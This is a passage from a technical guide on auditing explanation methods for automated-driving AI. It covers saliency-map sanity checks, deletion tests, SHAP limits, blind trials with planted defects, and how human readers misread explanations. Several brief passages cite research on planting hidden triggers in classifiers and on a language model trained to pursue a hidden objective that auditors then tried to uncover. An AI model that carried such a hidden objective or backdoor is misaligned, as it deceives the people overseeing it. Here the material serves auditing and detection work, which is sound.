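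Benchmark scores for reasoning cannot replace the comparison. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, the company reports scores of 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, 0.414 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5. A general-purpose model can therefore score higher at explaining driving scenes than the model that plans the path.

### What an auditor can use a trace for

Traces are useful for sorting large numbers of simulated drives. A program can search for runs in which the trace describes a stop but the path continues, or describes a clear road when the simulator has placed a pedestrian in front of the car. Each contradiction points to a possible fault in the trace, the plan or both. Comparing paths directly is more reliable than using traces to find runs in which an alteration changed the path.

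Traces can also suggest what to test. The target named in a trace is a good first object to remove. Alpamayo 2 Super can draw boxes around the objects it refers to, which would help an auditor edit the right one. If many traces give "the crossing" as the reason for slowing, the auditor has grounds to test streets without markings. A cue that never appears in the traces still needs testing if it often accompanied the right answer in the training data.

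NVIDIA says that traces help to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. If a trace omits a pedestrian, the network may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her without including her in the trace. The auditor can check by moving her and seeing whether the path changes.

Even a convincing trace cannot establish on its own that the car brakes for pedestrians, and a set of traces without contradictions cannot show that the plans are sound. The auditor should therefore also test a random sample of runs whose traces look normal, because a search based on the wording will miss runs where the plan changes but the wording stays the same.

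## Testing an explanation method before relying on it

A heatmap can look convincing even if it doesn't reflect what the network did, so an auditor has to test the explanation method before drawing conclusions from it. Researchers have not agreed on how to test one. Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany lists the need for standardised metrics among the seminar's key themes. An auditor can start with checks that take little effort, to rule out bad methods quickly, and save the more demanding checks for the methods that pass.

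### Repeatability

Many explanation methods involve chance. D-RISE, for example, uses random masks, so two runs with different random seeds produce slightly different maps. Suppose that the similarity scores vary from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each pixel is visible half the time. With 5,000 masks, the random error in a pixel's excess score is about

0.3/√5,000 ≈ 0.004.

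In the earlier example, pixels in the pedestrian's box had an excess of 0.15, so this error hardly affects them, but it is enough to reorder thousands of background pixels whose true excess is close to zero. Two good maps can therefore rank the pixels quite differently overall, so the auditor should compare the quantity that the finding depends on. In the street-lamp example, that was the 33-point gap between the day and night shares of attribution inside the box. If new seeds change these shares by two or three points, the gap remains, but if they change them by 15, the auditor needs more masks. Quadrupling the number of masks halves the error.

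The auditor then repeats the explanation after harmless changes to the input, such as shifting the image by two pixels or brightening it by 1%. The auditor counts only changes that leave the system's output practically the same. The method passes if its results vary only slightly more than they did between seeds.

If an explanation method produces different maps for two nearly identical images, the method may be unstable, or the model may really use different cues in each image, in which case the differing maps are faithful. Removing a highlighted cue from both images helps to tell these causes apart. Matching maps are weak evidence that the method is faithful, because a method that always highlights the centre of the image would also produce them.

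### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check for methods whose output doesn't depend on the model. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputes the saliency map at each step. This gradually erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning must change. In a second version, the tester trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

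They measured the change partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Randomising the weights had these effects on image classifiers:

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | Almost none |
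| Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two previous methods | Almost none |
| Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one | Looks similar, but the rank correlation falls to zero when positive and negative scores are kept apart |

The maps from guided backpropagation strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Such maps look sensible because edges trace the outlines of objects. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can be misleading. An auditor should therefore set a numerical limit in advance, for example a rank correlation below 0.2, on 100 images, between the maps made before and after randomising the layers nearest the output.

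*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions to object detectors. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* applied the first version to a driving detector. When all the weights were randomized, the maps looked meaningless, so the researchers considered the check passed. They judged the maps by looking at example images and did not use a numerical measure.

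They also kept the trained backbone, which extracts features from the images, and randomised only the decoder, which turns those features into detections. The maps became very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. They took the noise as evidence that the maps depend on the decoder. The remaining highlights suggest that part of a map's brightness comes from the backbone, which can respond to an object even if the rest of the detector does not use that response.

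Later work found that the result depends on how the tester sets up the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result varies with the task and the data. In a modified check using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised. The check is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps before and after randomisation appeared more similar on one correlation measure than on another.

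A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but perhaps not to reject it outright. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but the map could still highlight the wrong cue. The check also provides little information about D-RISE, which uses only the detector's outputs. A randomised detector no longer finds the pedestrian, so the map changes automatically.

### Deletion and insertion

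In a deletion test, the auditor removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records how the system's output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Auditors usually summarize each test by the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90. As the auditor deletes 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the image in the map's order, the score falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so the area is 0.23. If deleting pixels in random order gives 0.80, 0.55, 0.25 and 0, the area is 0.51, and the pixels the map ranks highest matter more to the score than randomly chosen ones.

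This test gives high scores to maps that show what the model relies on, even if they look wrong to people. If a detector depends on a lit patch of road, a map that highlights the patch will score well on this test but not on the pointing test described earlier.

In the multi-camera study, researchers ran deletion tests on the whole nuScenes validation set. They filled the deleted pixels with the image's mean colour and measured the effect on an overall detection score. All five methods they compared did better than random maps. Grad-CAM and a method that took the highest attention score across all layers did best, while attention from the last layer alone did worse. The study was part of AIthena, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for automated driving. A later project report, *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025), describes the same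 kind of test on a detector that combines cameras and lidar, with lidar points removed as well as pixels.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the score covered all the objects in a scene, and a map that simply marked every object would also have made the score fall quickly. To test whether a map explains the detection of a particular pedestrian, the auditor should measure the score for that pedestrian alone and compare the map with one for another object or with the same map moved elsewhere in the image. Scattered random pixels are too easy a baseline to beat.

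The main objection to deletion is that it creates images unlike any the network has seen. A detector may miss a pedestrian because the grey patch covering the deleted pixels is unfamiliar, even if those pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining the network on images with the pixels deleted. Many popular methods then did no better than ranking pixels at random. But retraining produces a different network from the one under audit.

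An auditor can repeat the test with several kinds of filling, such as the mean colour, a blur and a realistic background, and accept a method only if it beats the comparison maps with all of them. PhaseWin and similar search methods will pass this test largely by design, so they need a different check.

### Agreement between methods

The auditor can compare two methods that work in different ways, such as D-RISE and Grad-CAM, to see how often they highlight the same region. A possible criterion is that the highest-scoring tenth of each map overlaps by at least half in 80% of the sampled images.

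Agreement between two methods gives some reassurance, but they can share a weakness, such as favouring sharp edges. Disagreement does not show which method is wrong, and both may be right about different things. The plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while D-RISE measures the effect of hiding whole regions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way of choosing between them. An auditor, however, can choose by removing each disputed cue from the scene and checking which removal changes the output.

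### An impossibility result for SHAP and similar methods

Some methods have a limit that better settings cannot remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
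- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient. It also does not cover D-RISE, whose scores do not add up in this way.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Let the input be the strength of the paint at a crossing, from 0 for none to 100 for fresh, and let the current scene have a strength of 50. Network A brakes at 3 metres per second squared whenever the strength is between 40 and 60, so small differences in paint do not affect it. Network B brakes at 2 when the strength is 40, at 3 when it is 50 and at 4 when it is 60. Outside this range, the two networks behave in such a way that each brakes at an average of 1 over the baseline scenes.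 Completeness then forces the same score for paint in both cases:

3 − 1 = 2.

An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell which network would respond to slightly fainter paint.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two patterns of behaviour near the current input. The model must be flexible enough to represent simple functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can, and the baseline must include inputs outside the range in question. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a model that does, and specificity the probability of recognising one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

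specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin achieves 50% on both, and no rule based only on the scores can guarantee better. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't prove that more of the feature would raise the output.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so SHAP could still work well on the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. However, the image experiments treated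 single pixels as features, whereas an auditor of a driving system usually asks about whole objects.

The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. It therefore does not apply directly to the earlier SHAP examples, where a pedestrian or a painted crossing was either present or absent.

It leaves open the direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

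1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and will never report an effect that isn't there. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. The number grows steeply with the number of features that may act together. For ten pixels, about 20,000 trials give a probability above 90%. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take 17 minutes on recorded images, but at 30 seconds each in a closed-loop simulator they would take a week. That is a reason to let attributions narrow down the cues first.

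### A blind trial with planted defects

A trial with planted defects can measure whether an explanation helps someone find a fault, as long as the person reading the explanations does not know which models are defective. None of the checks so far measures this. Such a trial also works for counterfactuals and reasoning traces, for which randomised weights or deletion curves make little sense.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on planted cues, then tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept-based methods and rankings of the most influential training images. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model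 relied on a cue when it did not.

Driving images contain many cues that affect the whole frame, such as the colour cast of one camera or the motion blur that comes with speed. A network might respond to these cues, but no bright region on a heatmap would reveal them.

Newer trials have had mixed results. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to identify the trigger even when given images that contained it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did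 not. This is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but the trial covered only one model, which was not a driving system.

In driving research, the counterfactual methods OCTET, GIFT and DRIV-EX all revealed planted shortcuts, as described earlier. In OCTET's user study, everyone examined the same defective network, so the study could not measure how often people would suspect a sound one. An auditor needs both figures, and can get them as follows:

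1. List defects that would matter in the operational design domain (ODD), such as braking only for painted crossings or only for brake lights ahead. Include some that affect the whole image.
2. Have someone other than the reader make 20 copies of the model under audit. Train ten of them further on altered data until each has a defect, and give the other ten the same amount of extra training on unaltered data.
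3. Confirm by controlled changes that each defect is present in its own copy and absent from the ten sound ones. Check that the two groups do about equally well in ordinary validation.
4. Give the reader the copies in random order, with their explanations. The reader does not learn how many are defective, and for each copy decides whether to flag it and names the suspected cue.
5. Have a second reader judge the same copies from their outputs alone. If this reader does just as well, the explanations have added nothing.

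The auditor sets the pass criterion before the trial. It might require the first reader to flag at least 70% of the defective copies and at most 30% of the sound ones, and to do clearly better than the second reader.

Suppose that the first reader produces these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 defective copies | 8 | 2 |
| 10 sound copies | 3 | 7 |

The reader has met the numerical part of the criterion, but 20 copies is a small sample. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 97% for the detection rate and from 7% to 65% for the false alarm rate. A reader who picked 11 of the 20 copies at random would include at least eight defective ones about 3.5% of the time, so the explanations probably helped, but the trial is too small to estimate precisely how much. With 50 copies of each kind and the same proportions, the intervals would narrow to 66–90% and 18–45%.

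### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor now applies the method to the real system and believes beforehand that it has a 10% chance of a defect like those in the trial. Taking the trial's rates at face value, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a defect after a flag as

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08/0.35 ≈ 23%.

After a clean result it is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.02/0.65 ≈ 3%.

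Among 100 such systems, ten would have a defect. The reader would flag eight of those, along with 27 of the 90 sound systems, so only eight of the 35 flagged systems would have a defect. A flag is still useful because the reader has named a suspected cue, which the auditor can test directly with a controlled change.

A clean result is harder to follow up because it gives auditors nothing specific to test. The drop from 10% to 3% also depends on rates that the trial measured poorly. If the true rates were at the unfavourable ends of both intervals (44% of defects detected and 65% false alarms), a clean result would raise the probability of a defect to about 15%, and a flag would lower it to 7%. At the favourable ends, a flag would raise it to about 60%, and a clean result would lower it to less than 1%.

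Detection rates measured with planted defects hold only for similar defects. If all the planted defects involved visible objects, the trial doesn't show how often auditors would detect a network's reliance on motion blur. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones, because extra training on altered data can make a model depend on a cue more strongly than ordinary training would. The auditor can plant weaker versions to find the strength at which people reading the explanations begin to miss them.

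The copies treated as sound may have unknown faults, because they come from the system under audit. A flag on one of them may therefore point to a real fault, so the auditor should test the cue the reader named before counting the flag as a false alarm.

### How AIthena evaluated its explanations

AIthena set much easier targets for its explanations. *D5.1 Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems* (Arnautovic, Bassoumi and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 performance indicators for the project. (CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility.) Two directly concern explanations of the project's pedestrian detector. One requires 60% of users to find the explanation interface helpful. Under the other, every deployed model must have documents describing it and its data, and key models should have "explainable layers".

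A project could meet both targets with unfaithful explanations. Users may find a false but clear heatmap helpful, and the second target only requires that the documents and layers exist. The deletion tests described above come closer to measuring faithfulness, but none of the 24 indicators includes them.

The project also adapted D-RISE to a detector that uses several cameras. Aranjuelo and colleagues call the results promising because they are in line with expert reasoning, which is evidence of plausibility. They acknowledge that the saliency maps are slow to compute and that the background influences them even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Their online demonstrator may be more useful to an auditor than the maps. It lets users make controlled changes by hand, drawing objects into a scene or masking parts of it, and see how the prediction changes.

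Another part of the project comes closest to using a planted defect. Arnautovic and colleagues required one planner's training data to contain no roundabouts. A separate module, which estimates how competent the planner is in its current surroundings, then had to report lower competence at roundabouts. The team knew where the gap was because it had created it, so a module that failed to react would have failed the test. The module monitors the planner rather than explaining individual plans, but the same approach would work for an explanation method.

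### Who chooses the explanation

A manufacturer wants approval, and it usually knows its model far better than the auditor does. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examined situations where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A complex model's decision usually has several defensible explanations, depending on the method, its settings and the baseline data. There is no agreed way to tell which is correct, so whoever chooses the method also chooses among the explanations.

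In the simple SHAP calculation earlier, one form of SHAP gave the pedestrian 40% of the credit for braking that did not depend on her, and another gave her none. Both forms are in common use. A manufacturer could report the 40% figure without stating anything false.

Even honest selection can make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose that five methods each have the error rates from the invented trial and make their mistakes independently. For a defective model, the chance that at least one method gives a clean result is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. For a sound model it is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%. If the manufacturer reports only a clean result, the probability of a defect falls from 10% to

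(0.10 × 0.672) / (0.10 × 0.672 + 0.90 × 0.998) ≈ 7%,

compared with 3% if the auditor had chosen one method in advance. Real methods share some of their mistakes, which would reduce the difference. The manufacturer's engineers need not intend to deceive anyone, since they may simply discard maps that look wrong to them. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

The auditor should choose the method, its settings, the scenes and the pass criteria, and record them with a date before seeing any results. The manufacturer can point out technical errors in the plan but should not be able to replace a method after seeing its results. The audit record should include all runs and give the reason for discarding any of them.

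The auditor should also run the method on the release build, the exact version of the software that will go into the vehicles. Engineers often compress a network before installing it, and an explanation of the larger original may not apply to the compressed version. To confirm that the approved software and the tested software are identical, the auditor can compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. If the release build does not provide gradients, the auditor can use D-RISE or controlled changes.

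The blind trial requires the manufacturer's cooperation, because usually only the manufacturer can retrain its model. The auditor can specify the defects, have the manufacturer's engineers plant them, and ask a third party to shuffle the copies and keep the key. The engineers must not help read the explanations. Repeating the whole trial after every software update would be too expensive, but the cheaper checks take hours and can accompany each release. The auditor needs a new trial when the manufacturer changes the network's architecture or the auditor changes the explanation method, because the measured error rates apply only to that combination of network, method and reader.

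## How human auditors read and misread explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead the person who reads it. In several experiments, readers accepted explanations that should have made them suspicious, or stopped investigating once they had an explanation. Most of these readers were data scientists or members of the public, and most of the models were unrelated to driving. The results therefore show which mistakes auditors have to guard against, but not how often auditors would make them.

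### Accepting explanations that should raise suspicion

Data scientists know better than most people how models go wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model and an explanation tool to see whether they would notice six common problems. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do when ages are missing. This made the predictions peak sharply at 38. Some participants used SHAP, and others used the charts of a generalized additive model, a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

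On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Only four noticed the problem with the ages. One participant saw the peak and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were just as confident in the explanations, were no more likely to voice suspicion, and rated the model just as ready for use. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant.

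Heatmaps can produce the same misplaced confidence. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 people recruited online. In one task, people saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that identified bird species and judged whether each prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw heatmaps for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

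*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary greatly from person to person. This matters less for the second task, where people chose one of four options. A more important limit is that the researchers used birds and hid the species names so that people could not rely on their own knowledge. An auditor usually knows whether a pedestrian was present and wants to know why the car braked. HIVE did not test this situation, but its results give auditors good reason to distrust the feeling that a heatmap "looks right".

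### Missing the unusual case and stopping too soon

More information can also distract readers from the case in front of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw a formula with two features were better at anticipating the model's predictions.

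In the first two experiments, however, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a large error. The model greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who had seen the formula stayed closer to the inflated price. The researchers suspected that the numbers had kept these people from noticing the odd layout.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. But this experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, so the fourth gives clearer evidence. In that one, the researchers randomly chose who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the error if they saw no warning, but had no clear effect if they did.

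Readers may also do less work when they have an explanation. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data:

| Tool | Correct answers | Average time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Charts of a generalized additive model | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
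| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. People with a tool scored little better, and many chose the answer that looked most obvious in the chart. People without a tool more often read the documentation and wrote their own code. But they could also open hints, at least one of which contained an explanation chart, so the experiment does not show that charts are harmful in themselves. The charts may have done harm mainly because people used them instead of doing their own analysis.

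### Explanations that corrected a driver's mistakes

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified an experimental planner so that it ranked possible paths using named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". They displayed the concept scores to an experienced safety driver on a closed course or private lot. In three situations, the scores contradicted what the driver believed:

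| What the car did | Driver's belief | Concept scores | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone made it stop | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car drove on once the driver had moved it away from parked cars |
| Stopped next to a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though no vehicle was there | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
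| Stopped for a cyclist | The car handled cyclists safely | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The planner had ignored the cyclist, and a rule-based backup had stopped the car |

The cyclist case is the most relevant to an auditor because the car passed the test even though its planner had failed. The driver noticed the low score and then began the tests at lower speeds.

The researchers then showed videos of the three situations to 120 people online. One group also saw the explanations, while the other learned only that the car had been trained on human driving. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the driver's mistaken belief averaged 3.37 among people who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

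This is a large difference, but every explanation in the study pointed away from the driver's mistake, so people could do well by believing whatever they read. The study included no false explanations, so it did not test whether people could tell good explanations from bad ones. The concept scores were also unreliable. On average, a concept was present in only 23% of the cases where the network reported it. A mistaken concept can still be the real reason for a plan, as the imaginary stopped vehicle seems to have been. In the pick-up zone, however, the researchers used a version whose concept scores did not influence the plan.

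Unlike most of the other readers, the safety driver had a specific belief about a single event, saw an explanation that contradicted it, and could check which was right by moving the car or removing the cone. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study had to find faults without knowing what to look for. They could examine the data themselves, but one ran several tests and used the results to explain away the peak at 38. Even readers who can run tests therefore need to decide beforehand which results would count against the model.

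The counterfactual images in the OCTET study helped people find a planted defect, perhaps partly because they showed what would have changed the decision. Similarly, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) report in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that explanations of why a car did not do something else improved people's understanding the most.

### The shortage of studies with assessors

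Safety assessors and regulators are almost absent from this research. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether they, or safety engineers, read explanations of a driving system correctly.

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) comes closest to studying how auditors read explanations. Its participants had at least two years' experience with AI projects and thought aloud while working on a safety feature for Daimler trucks. But they were working out what explanations the feature should provide, not interpreting explanations to find faults.

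Other recent studies concern users. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) had people act as passengers in six simulated drives, including near-crashes and crashes, and collected the questions they asked the car. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured people's satisfaction and trust with questionnaires after they tried three explanation methods. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a blind test with planted flaws, but the auditor was a language model and the audited systems were medical.

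### A reading protocol

An audit team can design its procedure around the errors in these experiments. The following protocol has not itself undergone a published trial:

1. Before seeing an explanation, the reader looks at the scene and writes down what should determine the car's behaviour, which wrong cues might determine it instead, and anything unusual about the scene.
2. The reader then opens the explanation, names the cause it points to, and notes any difference from the expected cause.
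3. After reading a set of explanations, the reader predicts what the car will do in new scenes, and a colleague scores the predictions.
4. The set includes explanations from sound, defective and randomised models, and the reader does not know which are which.
5. A second reader does the same work without seeing the first reader's notes.

The first step makes it harder to accept a strange explanation simply because the tool produced it. If the reader has written "pedestrian" and the heatmap highlights a patch of lit road, the conflict is on record. The note about unusual features serves the same purpose as the warning in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment.

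The third step checks whether the reader has understood the system. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) similarly describes interpretability as a match between what a person expects a system to do and what it does. The new scenes have to separate the possible causes of the system's behavior. A scene with a pedestrian on a painted crossing is of little use because the system could be responding to either the pedestrian or the crossing.

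In an invented example, a reader concludes from a set of heatmaps that a car brakes for pedestrians and ignores crossing markings. A colleague selects 20 scenes with a pedestrian on an unmarked road and 20 with an empty painted crossing. The reader predicts braking in the first 20 and no braking in the others. The car brakes in 12 of the first 20 scenes and three of the others, so the reader is right in 12 + 17 = 29 of the 40 scenes, or 72.5%. Always predicting "no braking" would have been right in 8 + 17 = 25 scenes, or 62.5%, which suggests that the heatmaps gave the reader a poor understanding of this car.

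The reader can also give each prediction as a probability p that the car will brake. The colleague scores it as (p − o)², where o is 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the car does not brake, a reader who said 90% scores 0.81 and one who said 50% scores 0.25. The score therefore penalises misplaced confidence, which was common in the experiments.

The fourth step reuses the defective and sound copies from the blind trial with planted defects, this time to catch careless reading during the audit. A set might contain 100 heatmaps from the system under audit and ten each from a sound copy, a defective copy and a network with random weights. The team should show the random heatmaps with the real system's detections, because the random network's own output would reveal which heatmaps are random. If a reader finds nothing wrong with six of the ten random heatmaps,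 the team cannot rely on that reader's judgement that the other heatmaps are fine.

### Measuring agreement between two readers

Two readers will not always agree about which heatmaps suggest a fault. Suppose they independently read 100 heatmaps from the system, with these invented results:

| | Second reader flags | Second reader clears |
|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 20 | 10 |
| First reader clears | 10 | 60 |

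They agree on 80 of the 100 heatmaps, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each reader flags 30% and clears 70%. If they did so at random, they would both flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the heatmaps and both clear 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers get beyond chance, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

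κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, people often call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate. With 100 heatmaps, the 95% interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa can be low when faults are rare, even if the two readers seldom disagree. If both flag two of 100 heatmaps, both clear 88, and each flags five that the other clears, they agree on 90%, but kappa is only about 0.23. An audit report should therefore give these four counts as well as kappa.

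Readers can also agree closely and still be wrong. Two people who both expect heatmaps to highlight pedestrians may make the same mistake and reach a kappa of 1. Readers should therefore not settle their disagreements by discussion alone. In the first example, the team can remove only the suspected cue from each of the 40 scenes that at least one reader flagged, then replay the original and altered versions ten times each. At 30 seconds per replay, these 800 runs take less than seven hours on one simulator. The team should also test a random sample of the 60 scenes that both readers cleared.

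### What an auditor needs to know

The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not stop people from settling for plausible answers. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. An audit team should therefore not choose readers by their years of experience or by how sure they sound.

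Readers need to know what a method's scores mean before they start. A D-RISE reader, for example, should be able to explain what makes a region bright and why the brightest region may still be the wrong reason for a detection. Readers should also understand base rates, because what a flag means depends on how common defects are. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine learning practitioners used an explanation tool successfully, but they struggled with a related idea, the probability of each class before any evidence. The study found that even experienced people needed a good tutorial.

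Training should include practice cases with known answers. When Kim and colleagues told participants how well they had done, the participants' ratings of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Practice on heatmaps from defective models, with similar feedback, could correct an auditor's overconfidence before the audit begins.

One person rarely has all the necessary skills. Someone who knows neural networks may not realise that people in part of the operational design domain (ODD) often cross away from marked crossings. A road safety expert may know this but misread a SHAP chart. Pairing them as the two readers makes shared blind spots less likely. The team also needs someone who can design a controlled change and judge whether its result could be due to chance.

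### What a non-specialist authority can check for itself

An approval authority without machine learning experts can check much of this work without interpreting any heatmaps. It can confirm that the readers recorded their expected causes before they received the explanations, and count how many random heatmaps each reader cleared. It can also compare each reader's prediction score with the score from always giving the more common answer, and recalculate kappa from the four numbers with a calculator.

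The authority can also set the prediction test itself. If it has done its own test runs, as the Dutch authority did for Tesla's FSD (Supervised), it could give the auditor the starting conditions of 40 runs, withhold the results and ask what the car did. It could then stage a few of the scenes on which the two readers disagreed and see what the car does.

These checks require only honest records and some knowledge of driving. They do not show whether the planted defects were realistic, whether the scenes were altered properly, or whether the explanation method suited the network. For those questions, the authority needs a specialist who does not work for the manufacturer or the audit team.

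## Using the findings in the safety case and the verdict

After confirming a fault, an audit team has to work out which claims in the safety case the fault affects. A safety case is usually a tree of claims. The top claim, for example that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD), rests on narrower claims, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest ones. An explanation can suggest a new test, support a claim about how the model works, or give a reason to doubt one of the manufacturer's claims.

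This section uses the invented car from the crossing experiment as its example throughout. The car braked for 99% of pedestrians at painted crossings and 64% elsewhere. All other figures about the car, its manufacturer and its audit are also invented.

### Explanations as a source of tests

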